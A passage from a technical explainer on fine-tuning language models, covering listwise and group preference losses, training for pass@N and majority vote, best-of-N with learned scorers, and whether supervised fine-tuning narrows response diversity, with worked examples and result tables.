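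Another approach replaces the ranking with a target probability for each candidate. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns the implicit scores into probabilities with a softmax and minimises the cross-entropy between the targets and these probabilities. If the targets for A to D were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the softmax gave 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the changes would be +0.2, −0.1, −0.1 and 0. Training stops changing the scores once the two distributions match, whereas the Plackett–Luce loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow. The targets can also mix several standards, such as helpfulness and honesty, in proportions the developer chooses.

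### Accepted and rejected groups

A developer may know which responses are acceptable without having a reliable order for them. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, train on two groups instead of a ranking. Their method, MPO, imagines drawing one response from all the candidates in proportion to strength, and maximises the chance that it comes from the accepted group:

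L_MPO = −log[(the sum of exp(g) over accepted responses) / (the sum of exp(g) over all responses)]

This loss is the DPO loss when each group has one response, and the first stage of Plackett–Luce when there is one accepted response and several rejected ones.

Suppose we accept A and B and reject C and D. With the model's probabilities as strengths, the accepted group has 0.6 of the total, and the scores of A, B, C and D change by +0.13, +0.27, −0.3 and −0.1. B gains twice as much as A because it was already twice as strong. The loss doesn't rank A against B, but the step still widens B's lead over A, the best response. The loss would be just as low if nearly all the probability went to one accepted response, so it does nothing to keep the accepted responses equally likely.

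GraphDPO behaves differently with the same two groups because it compares each accepted response separately with the rejected ones. Before averaging, A gains 0.67 and B gains 0.50, so the weaker accepted response catches up. Liu and colleagues credit this difference for GraphDPO's lead over MPO on maths problems, where there are only two groups.

A weighted version of MPO uses scores from a reward model, accepting responses that score above the prompt's average and rejecting the rest. It then adds a term to each implicit score in proportion to the response's distance from that average. As a result, training puts more weight on raising the probability of the responses furthest above the average and lowering the probability of those furthest below it.

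Gupta and colleagues trained a Mistral and a Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback after SFT and measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4% | 6.2% |
| DPO | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| One accepted against several rejected | 15.2% | 17.3% |
| MPO | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| Weighted MPO | 20.3% | 20.1% |

Adding only rejected responses made little difference, while using several accepted responses as well helped a little more. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sampled five new responses per prompt, accepted the top two and rejected the bottom two. MPO reached 49.0%, compared with 40.3% for DPO. But they took the DPO figure from an earlier paper, so differences in the sampled responses or the reward model may account for part of the gap.

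### Choosing from 32 samples

Sampling many responses is easy, but training on all of them takes a lot of memory, and many are nearly the same. In *AMPO* (2025), Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues therefore sample 32 responses per prompt, score them with a reward model and train on a small selection. They always accept the highest-scoring response and compare three ways of choosing the rejected ones.

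The simplest takes the lowest-scoring responses. These often resemble one another, so the model may get the same lesson several times and never learn to avoid a different kind of mistake. The second method, Coreset, turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning, sorts the vectors into clusters and takes the worst response from each cluster. The third, Opt-Select, looks for the set S of rejected responses that minimises

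cost(S) = the sum, over all responses i, of exp(r̄ − r_i) × (the distance from i to the nearest response in S)

where r_i is the reward of response i and r̄ the average reward. A bad response has a large weight, so the cost is low only if every bad response is close to one in the set.

Opt-Select assumes that lowering one response's probability also lowers that of similar responses, much as in Ren and Sutherland's analysis of a training step. Its selection provably gives the highest expected reward if this effect fades in a fixed way with the distance between responses, though real networks may not satisfy that condition exactly.

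All the AlpacaEval 2 results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Best against worst, with SimPO | 47.6% | 44.7% |
| Best against the lowest-scoring | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Best against Opt-Select's choice | 51.6% | 51.2% |
| Best against Coreset's choice | 52.4% | 52.1% |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training on just the best and worst responses. Using several rejected responses added about three points, and choosing them from different clusters added another 1.6. Some of the three-point gain may be due to the change of loss. Tang and Feng's standard error for raw win rates on this benchmark was about 1.7 points, so the order of the three selection methods is uncertain. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts, the gap between Coreset (39.4%) and choosing the lowest-scoring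 responses (35.3%) was larger.

### When a third candidate changes the odds

DPO, the Plackett–Luce losses and MPO all give each response a score that doesn't depend on the other candidates. Under Plackett–Luce, the odds of choosing A over B are u_A to u_B whether or not C is available. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

People's choices don't satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which the Plackett–Luce model assumes. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *RLHF and IIA* with guesses about someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" each win half the time. Adding "feline" as a third option should split the cat lovers and leave "dog" at one half. But a Plackett–Luce model that gives the three words equal strengths predicts one third for each.

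Their main experiment shows how this can reverse what a reward model learns. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and GPT-4's answers were more informative than GPT-3.5's short ones. When annotators choose between one answer from each model and most prefer GPT-4's, the reward model learns to score GPT-4's answers higher. When they choose from one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it can learn to score GPT-3.5's higher, even though a large majority still prefers GPT-4's.

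Suppose annotators choose the best of three informative answers and one short answer, and 70% prefer informative answers and pick evenly among the three. Each informative answer then wins 23% of the time and the short one 30%, so the short answer gets the highest score. The informative answers score higher only if more than 75% of annotators prefer them. Full rankings cause the opposite error. If annotators rank answers of the same kind at random, a Plackett–Luce model scores the informative answers higher once about 41% of annotators prefer them. Pairs that contain one answer of each kind give the correct threshold of 50%.

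Listwise training is more prone to this problem than DPO, because several samples from one model often include near-duplicates. Selecting responses from different clusters, as AMPO does, should reduce the problem. In Tripathi and colleagues' tests, judges sometimes reversed their order of two responses when the third one changed, and a fixed score for each response can't represent such reversals.

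In social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, the same name refers to a different property, that adding an option to a vote should not change how the group ranks the others. According to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), standard training on human feedback lacks this property. In the paper's example, people prefer response B to response R, but adding comparisons with a third response can make the reward model score R above B.

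Several newer models relax the Plackett–Luce assumption. One of them, Mallows-RMJ, gives the best candidate in a set a weight of 1, the second φ, the third φ² and so on, with φ between 0 and 1. At φ = 0.5, the odds of A over C are 2 to 1 when they are the only candidates and 4 to 1 when B, which ranks between them, is added. Adding D, which ranks below both, doesn't change the odds. But the model uses only the candidates' order, so it still treats equivalent answers such as "cat" and "feline" as different.

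Mixtures handle that example better. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) models a population as several types of people, each with their own Plackett–Luce scores. With equal numbers of dog lovers and cat lovers, "dog" keeps close to half the choices when "feline" is added, even though each type satisfies independence. Tang and Feng also mention nested logit and probit, two older models that let similar options share random variation in their appeal, but they haven't tested either for training language models. *DeepHalo* (2026) models choices with a neural network in which an option's appeal depends on the other options. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) drops transitivity instead, so a model can represent someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples.

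### Equal compute and other judges

Training on more candidates takes longer per prompt, so a fair test has to give DPO the same resources. Gupta and colleagues compared MPO and DPO on Mistral-7B after equal training time. MPO was ahead at every point they measured, which suggests that the extra responses were worth the time, although a model judged the results. In Tang and Feng's experiments, training took 2.3 hours with two candidates and 3.5 hours with five. They didn't equalise the time, but Mallows-RMJ achieved about two-thirds of its gain over DPO in raw win rate with a single pair, so changing the loss seems to have mattered more than adding candidates.

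Wu and colleagues' experiments with newly sampled responses support the same conclusion. After each update, the 8-billion-parameter model produced new candidates and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 25.0% of the time with two candidates and 23.8% with four. With the robust loss at ρ = 0.05, which corrects for noise, the figures were 27.7% and 28.9%. Going from two candidates to four therefore helped only with the robust loss, and by about one point.

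Liu and colleagues provide the best test that doesn't use a model judge. They scored answers to competition problems from MATH-500 by exact match, and programs written for APPS programming tasks by running tests. For every preference method, they sampled eight responses per prompt from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 80.9% | 32.8% | 44.2% |
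| SFT on reference solutions | 84.2% | 54.8% | 59.1% |
| DPO, best against worst | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| PRO | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| MPO | 90.0% | 84.5% | 67.7% |
| GraphDPO, no reference solutions | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

PRO, which uses strict rankings, beat DPO by 1.8 points on GSM8K but made no clear difference on the other two benchmarks. MPO's lead also disappeared on APPS, where sorting programs into two groups ignores how many tests each one passed. GraphDPO beat DPO by four to six points on all three benchmarks.

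DPO and GraphDPO both had eight responses per prompt, but DPO used only two of them in each update, while GraphDPO used all eight. Another experiment suggests that this difference wasn't the main reason for GraphDPO's success. With two samples per prompt, GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K and PRO scored 86.7%. For two responses, the GraphDPO and PRO losses differ only when the responses tie, in which case GraphDPO skips the comparison and PRO trains on an arbitrary order. GraphDPO's lead at two samples therefore probably came from ignoring ties, and it was more than half of the 3.7-point lead over PRO at eight samples. The comparison used one random seed, so the exact share is uncertain.

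The model's starting score on MATH-500 was very low. The model normally reasons at length, but the researchers limited its responses to 2,000 tokens in training, so part of every method's gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

Sun and colleagues' method also improved scores on tests with fixed answers. Averaged over six benchmarks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 63.3% after training with it, compared with 58.4% after DPO. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 85.4% on a test of working out what pronouns refer to, but fell slightly on the MMLU exam questions. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the average rose by one point. On the two smallest models, DPO and SimPO had almost identical scores on several benchmarks, which suggests that neither had changed those models much. Part of the new method's lead there may therefore come from weakly trained baselines.

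## When success means that at least one of N samples is right

For some tasks, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests or proofs that software can check, a user needs only one right response. The usual measure for such tasks is pass@N, the chance that at least one of N independent samples is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so for one problem

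pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

On a single problem, anything that raises p raises pass@N for every N. But a test set's score is the average over its problems, so the model with the higher pass@1 can have the lower pass@N. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two problems. One model is certain of its answer to each problem, so it gives the same answer in every sample. It is right about one of the two, so its pass@N is 50% for every N. A second model gives the right answer to each problem 10% of the time. It reaches 47% with six samples, overtakes the first model with seven (52%) and reaches 99% with fifty.

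### Pass@256 falls as pass@1 rises

Chen and colleagues found that ordinary SFT moves a real model towards the first kind. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, training it to give the answer with no written reasoning, and tested it on 500 other problems.

| Passes through the training data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
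| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Four training passes are best for a user who samples once, but one pass is best for a user who samples 256 times. The 70-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same pattern, with pass@256 falling from 68.8% to 44.2%.

When a model answers without showing its working, many of its successes at large N must be lucky guesses. The researchers also tested the smaller model on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Pass@4k fell from 80.5% to 35.8% over the four training passes, but 4,000 uniformly random guesses would succeed about 98% of the time. So the falling scores mainly reflect a narrower spread of guesses, and don't necessarily mean that the model became worse at mathematics.

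The spread did narrow. The probability of the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it picks the most probable token at every step, rose with each pass. By the end, only a small portion of the model's highly confident answers were correct. Sampling such a model again mostly returns the same wrong answer.

How confident a model should be depends on how many samples it gets. Suppose its first choice is right on 60% of problems, its second choice is right on the other 40%, and it cannot distinguish the two kinds of problem. With one sample, it should always give its first choice. With two, it should give its first choice with probability 0.6, which raises its success rate from 60% to 76%. With eight, the best probability is 0.51. Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the best confidence in more general cases, and both bounds fall as N grows.

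In this example, cross-entropy doesn't favour certainty either. On an endless supply of fresh problems, the SFT loss is lowest when the favourite has a probability of 0.6, which is also the best value for two samples. Chen and colleagues describe minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising pass@1, but that holds only when the model can fit every training answer perfectly. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the exact relation for one problem, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's weights:

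∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

SFT therefore already gives some credit for success in several attempts. The overconfidence probably comes from training repeatedly on the same 12,000 answers, since a model can push the probability of a memorised answer close to 1 and then assign equally high probabilities to its answers on new problems.

Easy problems become the most harmful as training continues. At two points in the first pass through the data, the researchers calculated how a training step on unseen problems of each difficulty level would change a pass@256 loss on the test set. At 11% of the way through, problems at every level lowered the loss. At 86%, problems at the second-easiest level no longer lowered it, and those at the easiest level raised it.

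### Direct coverage optimisation

Their remedy, direct coverage optimisation (DCO), replaces the probability in the SFT loss with pass@N. With p now standing for the model's probability of the training answer, the loss on one example is

L_DCO = −log[1 − (1 − p)^N]

When N = 1, this is the ordinary SFT loss. To see what changes at larger N, compare how fast each loss falls as p rises. The SFT loss, −log p, falls at a rate of 1/p. The new loss falls at a rate of N(1 − p)^(N−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^N]. Dividing the second rate by the first gives

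weight = N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1) / [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The gradient of the new loss is the SFT gradient multiplied by this weight. For N = 4, the weight is about 0.85 at p = 0.1 and 0.27 at p = 0.5. The table shows how strongly four objectives push up p on a hard problem and an easier one.

| Objective | Push at p = 0.1 | Push at p = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SFT | 10 | 2 | 5 |
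| Average pass@4 | 2.92 | 0.50 | 5.8 |
| DCO with N = 4 | 8.48 | 0.53 | 15.9 |

SFT already favours the hard problem by five to one, and DCO favours it by almost sixteen to one. When N is large, the weight drops while p is still small. It is about 0.58 at p = 1/N and 0.03 at p = 5/N, so a model trained for N = 256 practically stops learning from an example once it answers correctly 2% of the time. Batches would then fill with examples that contribute almost nothing, so the researchers replaced any example whose weight fell below 0.3 with a new one.

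Training with N = 256 left the model far less confident in its greedy answers than SFT did. For each number of samples drawn at test time, the best model was one trained with a similar N, and models trained for a large N did poorly with only a few samples.

DCO uses the same instruction-response pairs as SFT, without rejected responses or rankings. SFT weights the examples poorly for pass@N, but a developer can correct the weights without collecting preferences, because pass@N depends on the model only through p, which is already in the SFT loss. Reweighting wouldn't be enough for a full ranking, which also orders the losing responses.

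### Written reasoning and formal proofs

Most models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes p harder to calculate. Many solutions can lead to the same answer, and the probability of the answer is the sum of the probabilities of all those solutions. Chen and colleagues estimated p by sampling 64 solutions to each training problem, and left out problems that the model solved more than 10% of the time. They estimated that the sampling takes about ten times as much computation as the training step.

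| Training on written solutions | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 1 pass | 4.3% | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| SFT, 3 passes | 9.0% | 41.6% | 61.7% |
| SFT, 5 passes | 9.9% | 40.9% | 60.9% |
| Approximate DCO, 5 passes | 7.8% | 42.8% | 64.3% |

With written reasoning, SFT did much less harm. Pass@64 rose by ten points over the first three passes and then fell by less than one point. The model's confidence in its most likely answers rose only slightly. The approximate DCO still gained 3.4 points at pass@64 after five passes, but lost 2.1 points at pass@1.

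Formal proofs suit pass@N better than these maths questions, because a proof assistant can check a proof without a known one to compare it with. The researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. On the MiniF2F benchmark, with about 4,000 attempts per theorem, the model proved 37.4% of the theorems after SFT and 38.7% after DCO on whole proofs.

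They then applied the weight to each step of a proof separately, replacing N with a setting called N_eff. This discourages the model from giving any one step a probability much above 1/N_eff, so it explores roughly N_eff options at each step. A larger N_eff covers more kinds of proof but makes long proofs harder to find. With N_eff = 8, a four-step proof has a probability of about 1 in 8⁴, or 1 in 4,096.

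No single setting of N_eff clearly beat SFT. On a test set of 2,000 theorems from Lean's mathematics library, success rates ranged from 55.6% for SFT to 56.5% for the best setting. When the researchers pooled the attempts of five models with different settings, including SFT, the pool proved 62.2% of the theorems, compared with 57.0% for the SFT model alone with the same total number of attempts. Some of that gain may come from using five separately trained models, since the researchers didn't compare the pool with five separately trained SFT models.

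### Training for other uses of several samples

Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, turn DCO into a general recipe. Let q be the chance that the whole procedure, such as sampling N times and checking, produces the right answer. The loss is −log q, and if q depends only on p, the weight on the SFT gradient is

weight = (p / q) × (the rate at which q rises with p)

For pass@N, q is 1 − (1 − p)^N and the recipe recovers DCO. The researchers confirmed that it also works on Mistral-7B-Instruct, which they trained on the answers to 5,000 MATH problems. Every model had two passes of ordinary SFT before training continued with different losses.

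| Loss | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@32 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.8% | 37.9% | 53.7% | 59.8% |
| N = 4 | 15.2% | 39.9% | 57.5% | 63.8% |
| N = 16 | 14.5% | 40.3% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| N = 64 | 13.5% | 38.7% | 59.3% | 67.6% |

Training for N = 64 raised pass@64 by 7.8 points and lowered pass@1 by 2.3. A developer who is unsure how many samples users will draw might prefer N = 16, which gives most of the gain in pass@64 with a little over half the drop in pass@1. The standard errors are about two points, but all the models were tested on the same 500 problems, so the differences between them are probably more reliable than that.

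The same idea applies to reinforcement learning, which usually maximizes the average of q rather than the average of log q. For pass@N, the weight on each problem then becomes N(1 − p)^(N−1). *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) explains that a correct sample counts in proportion to the chance that the other N − 1 samples all fail, because otherwise the user would already have a right answer.

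Ousherovitch and Tewari report that training for pass@16 in this way raised pass@32 from 35.8% to 40.0%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the weighting, because they calculated the weight using the probability of the entire sampled response as p. A long solution has a tiny probability even when the model nearly always solves the problem, so most responses should have received nearly the same weight.

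In another experiment, they used pass@16 training only in the SFT stage, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. The final pass@1 was 5.6%, compared with 4.1% after ordinary SFT. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can make progress on a problem only if at least one sample is right, and pass@16 training had made that more likely. The result is only suggestive because there were just 100 test problems.

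### Why single attempts get worse

Training for pass@N can lower pass@1, even though both objectives increase with p, the chance that a single sample is right, on every problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) traces the conflict to the weights that all problems share. An update that helps with one problem can hurt another, and pass@N training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. If the updates for those problems tend to harm the rest, pass@1 falls while pass@N rises.

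They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model for pass@8 with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five runs, pass@8 rose by 1.65 points from 83.8%, while pass@1 fell by 2.40 points from 70.1%. During training they also compared the directions in which the two objectives would move the model. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, began at 0.03 and ended at −0.25, so by the end a small step to improve pass@8 would also lower pass@1.

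On this account, the loss of single-attempt accuracy depends on the problems. Barakat and colleagues prove that if no problem's update conflicts with the average update, a small training step to raise pass@N can't lower pass@1. They suggest checking whether the hard problems in a dataset conflict with the others before choosing a large N, and limiting the weights or combining the two objectives if they do. The drop matters to developers because many users sample only once, and for many requests nobody can reliably check the answers.

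### Majority vote

Without a checker, several samples can still be used by taking a majority vote, which returns the most common final answer. The right answer must then be more common than each wrong one, so the result depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as on p. If p is 0.35, the right answer will usually win when the most likely wrong answer has a probability of 0.1 and lose when it has a probability of 0.5.

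SFT data contain no rivals. Ousherovitch and Tewari therefore approximate a win as at least k votes out of N, for a fixed k:

q = the sum, for i from k to N, of [N! / (i!(N − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(N−i)

With eight votes, k = 3 worked best in the experiments. The weight on the SFT gradient is then 2.6 at p = 0.1, 0.77 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.9, so training concentrates on answers that don't yet have enough votes and puts almost no weight on those that would win easily.

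They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on written solutions to problems from the three easier levels of MATH. Accuracy rose from 23.3% to 24.8% with 8 votes, from 23.6% to 25.9% with 16, and from 23.9% to 24.9% with 64. These gains are at most about one standard error, and they had tried three values of k for each N. At N = 64, the lowest threshold did slightly worse than SFT. They also used the probability of the single reference solution as p, which makes nearly every problem look hard. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.00003.

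Information about wrong answers seems to help. In a small experiment with 64 votes, SFT scored 16.2%, the weighted loss scored 17.6%, and SFT with an added penalty on wrong tokens sampled from the model scored 18.2%. In reinforcement learning, the samples include complete wrong answers, so the researchers could set k for each problem according to its most common wrong answer. Training for four votes then raised accuracy with sixteen votes from 19.2% to 23.0%. Training for eight reached only 20.9%, so these results are also quite noisy.

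### Best-of-N with a learned scorer

In best-of-N sampling, a scorer picks one response from the N samples. If the scorer always picks a right answer when there is one, the success rate equals pass@N. In the four-candidate example, a perfect scorer with eight samples would return A with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, developed training methods for this procedure at about the same time as DCO. Their version of SFT makes the demonstrated response more probable as the output of best-of-N, which they approximate as

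p_best(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) × exp(λ_N × w(x, y))

Here w(x, y) is the chance that the scorer rates y at least as high as a fresh sample from the model, and λ_N grows with N. On MATH, ordinary SFT made a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model worse. The new version improved as the N it was trained for increased, up to 32, both with a learned scorer and on pass@N.

Their larger gains came from reinforcement learning. Methods that rewarded at least one right answer among the samples raised pass@32 on MATH from 60.0% to 67.0%, while ordinary reinforcement learning slightly lowered it. On the HumanEval programming test, pass@16 rose from 61.6% to 67.1% with one of the new methods and fell to 59.8% with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the reward is either right or wrong and the model trains only on its correct samples, the weight in their formula equals DCO's.

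A learned scorer makes mistakes, and more samples give it more chances to make them. Pass@N cannot fall as N grows, but best-of-N accuracy often did, especially at high temperatures, where the model produced more bad responses that the scorer could wrongly rate highly. Training the model for many samples, with the same scorer in the loop, raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8% and single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%. It did not significantly improve pass@N, so the model had apparently learned to give responses that this scorer judged correctly, without solving many more problems.

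## Does supervised fine-tuning narrow the range of responses?

SFT on the MATH problems lowered Llama-3-8B's pass@256, and the model's guesses also became less varied. Many researchers think that SFT generally reduces variety and causes mode collapse, in which a model's samples resemble one another more than samples from the target population do. Others have found that SFT can also make responses more varied. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides compare the model with different things.

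### How often two samples coincide

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide, or "collide". For a distribution p over responses, this collision probability is

C(p) = the sum, over all responses y, of p(y)²

They compare a model q with a target population p through the ratio

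R = C(q) / C(p)

When R = 1, the model's responses are as varied as the population's. If R is above 1, the model shows mode collapse, and if R is below 1, its responses are too varied. 1/C(p) is the number of equally likely responses that would coincide as often as responses drawn from p.

Take a survey question with four possible answers. The table shows how a population might answer it, along with three possible models.

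| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.30 | – |
| Collapsed model | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.73 |
| Uniform model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Reversed model | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

People's answers are as varied as 3.3 equally likely options, and the collapsed model's are as varied as 1.9. The reversed model's answers are exactly as varied as people's but express the wrong opinions, so a ratio of 1 between a model's variety and people's doesn't prove that the model represents the population.

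Two long responses, such as stories or programs, almost never match word for word. One can instead score the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1, and C is then the average similarity of two samples.

### Evidence of narrowing, and losses meant to prevent it

The broadest evidence that SFT narrows responses comes from Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca's instructions, then used Self-BLEU to measure how much a model's responses to the same prompt overlap in words and phrases. After ordinary SFT, the overlap rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on short stories, a model that its developers had already post-trained and that kept reasoning step by step.

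These are the results for OLMo 2 13B, which had been through pretraining only. A model judge scored quality from 0 to 5.

| Training loss | Stories: overlap | Stories: quality | Short prompts: overlap | Short prompts: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 |
| Focal loss | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 |
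| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 |

Ordinary SFT roughly doubled the overlap on stories and tripled it on short prompts. It also made the responses much better, so some of the variety it removed was probably bad writing. Another loss function in the study, λ-PR, cut the overlap on stories to 3.9, but quality dropped to 3.0, which is too low to justify the reduced overlap.

The last three losses in the table are meant to preserve variety. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced one of them, GEM, in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They attribute the narrowing to two features of cross-entropy. Each training step takes probability from every non-target token, including good alternatives, so training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely. Cross-entropy also keeps raising the target's probability until it reaches 1.

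GEM takes more from the strongest competitors and less from unlikely tokens. If f is the model's next-token distribution, GEM makes a sharpened copy q by raising each probability to the power 1/β and rescaling, with β between 0 and 1. It then minimises

L_GEM = [the sum, over tokens y, of q(y) × log f(y)] − log f(target)

and treats q as fixed during the step. The scores then change in proportion to the target minus q instead of the target minus f. In the four-candidate example, with A as the target and Li and colleagues' setting of β = 0.7, the changes are +0.83, −0.46, −0.31 and −0.06, compared with +0.8, −0.4, −0.3 and −0.1 under cross-entropy. GEM therefore gives the rarest response some protection at the expense of the most common one.

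When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, the entropy of the model's output was 0.42 with the cross-entropy loss and 0.76 with the GEM loss. On the HumanEval programming test, GEM raised pass@100 from 75.5% to 82.5% and barely changed the success rate of single attempts.

Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy applied to the sharpened copy:

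L = −β × log q(target)

Training therefore fits the sharpened copy to the data, and the model itself ends up flatter than the data. If a model were trained with GEM on unlimited answers to the survey question above, it would give the four options probabilities of 0.36, 0.29, 0.22 and 0.13, with a ratio of 0.92. This deliberate error may cancel some of the narrowing when there is little data, but with plenty of data it makes the model's answers more varied than those of the people it should represent.

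Klypa and Cherednichenko themselves attribute the narrowing to two causes. One is forgetting, in which the model loses some of the variety it learned in pretraining. They call the other "ignorance", meaning that the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. GEM addresses the first. For the second they use focal loss, a method from computer vision that reduces the influence of tokens the model already predicts well. Their own loss, TOFU (tempered focal), combines the two:

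L_TOFU = −g(p) × β × log q(target)

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ−1) × log p

Here p is the model's probability for the target token, and γ controls how quickly the weight g(p) drops as p rises. Training treats g(p) as a fixed number. With γ = 2, a token with probability 0.1 gets a weight of 1.22 and one with probability 0.9 gets 0.03.

Focal loss and GEM each reduced the overlap, and TOFU reduced it further, which fits the idea of two causes. But both of TOFU's components also make a model less confident in general, and that alone would reduce overlap. The gain is useful whichever explanation is right. On the MinervaMath problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with TOFU solved 38.6% at least once in several attempts, compared with 30.9% after ordinary SFT. Its average success rate was slightly lower, at 14.7% compared with 15.1%.

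Encouraging variety at every token can do harm in mathematics, where many tokens have only one sensible value. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, therefore add a penalty to cross-entropy only where the model sees real alternatives:

L_SED = the sum, over positions t, of [−log p_t + λ × M_t × (p_t − ½)²]

p_t is the probability of the target token. M_t is 1 if the model's two most probable tokens together fall below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments λ is 1, and the threshold selects about 30% of positions. At those positions, the penalty cancels 28% of cross-entropy's push when p_t is 0.7 and 72% when it is 0.9. Below 0.5 it pushes in the same direction as cross-entropy.

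On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this lowered Self-BLEU from 43.1 to 35.6, compared with 38.5 for GEM. Average accuracy on eight mathematics tests was about the same after SFT, but after further reinforcement learning it was 37.7%, compared with 35.7% for the model that started with ordinary SFT. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 1.2 points.

These gains depend on the settings. Other thresholds and token counts gave the Llama model averages between 34.2% and 36.9%, some lower than with cross-entropy. The reported result is the best of six. GEM's extra variety didn't help here either. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with GEM scored 32.7%, three points below the one trained with ordinary SFT.

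### When the model has a population to imitate

All these comparisons are with an untuned model or one trained with another loss. Skobelev and colleagues instead compare the model with the people whose responses it was trained on, and they argue that cross-entropy has no built-in tendency to narrow the range of responses.

Imagine repeating the training many times, each time with fresh data from the same population. Let b(y) be the average probability the trained models give to response y, minus the true probability. Then

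average C(q) − C(p) = V + [the sum of b(y)²] + [2 × the sum of p(y) × b(y)]

where V is the variance of the models' probabilities from run to run, summed over the responses. V and the squared errors can never be negative, so they push towards mode collapse. The last term is negative if the models underrate the common responses, and it can outweigh the other two. If every run produced the uniform model in the survey example, the three terms would be 0, 0.05 and −0.10, and the model would be too varied. For the collapsed model they are 0, 0.14 and 0.08.

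Variance alone can cause a severe collapse. Suppose each run trains a model on a single person's answer, and the model always repeats it. The answers averaged over many runs match the population perfectly, so b is zero. But any one model gives the same answer every time, so V is 0.70 and R is 3.3.

Skobelev and colleagues trained 20,000 small transformers on two artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random weights produced output that was too varied when trained on the smallest dataset and too narrow when trained on most larger ones. For models first trained to favour a few common tokens, narrowing was most severe with the smallest dataset, and most of it came from variance between training runs.

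As a model gets closer to the population, errors in both directions must shrink. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

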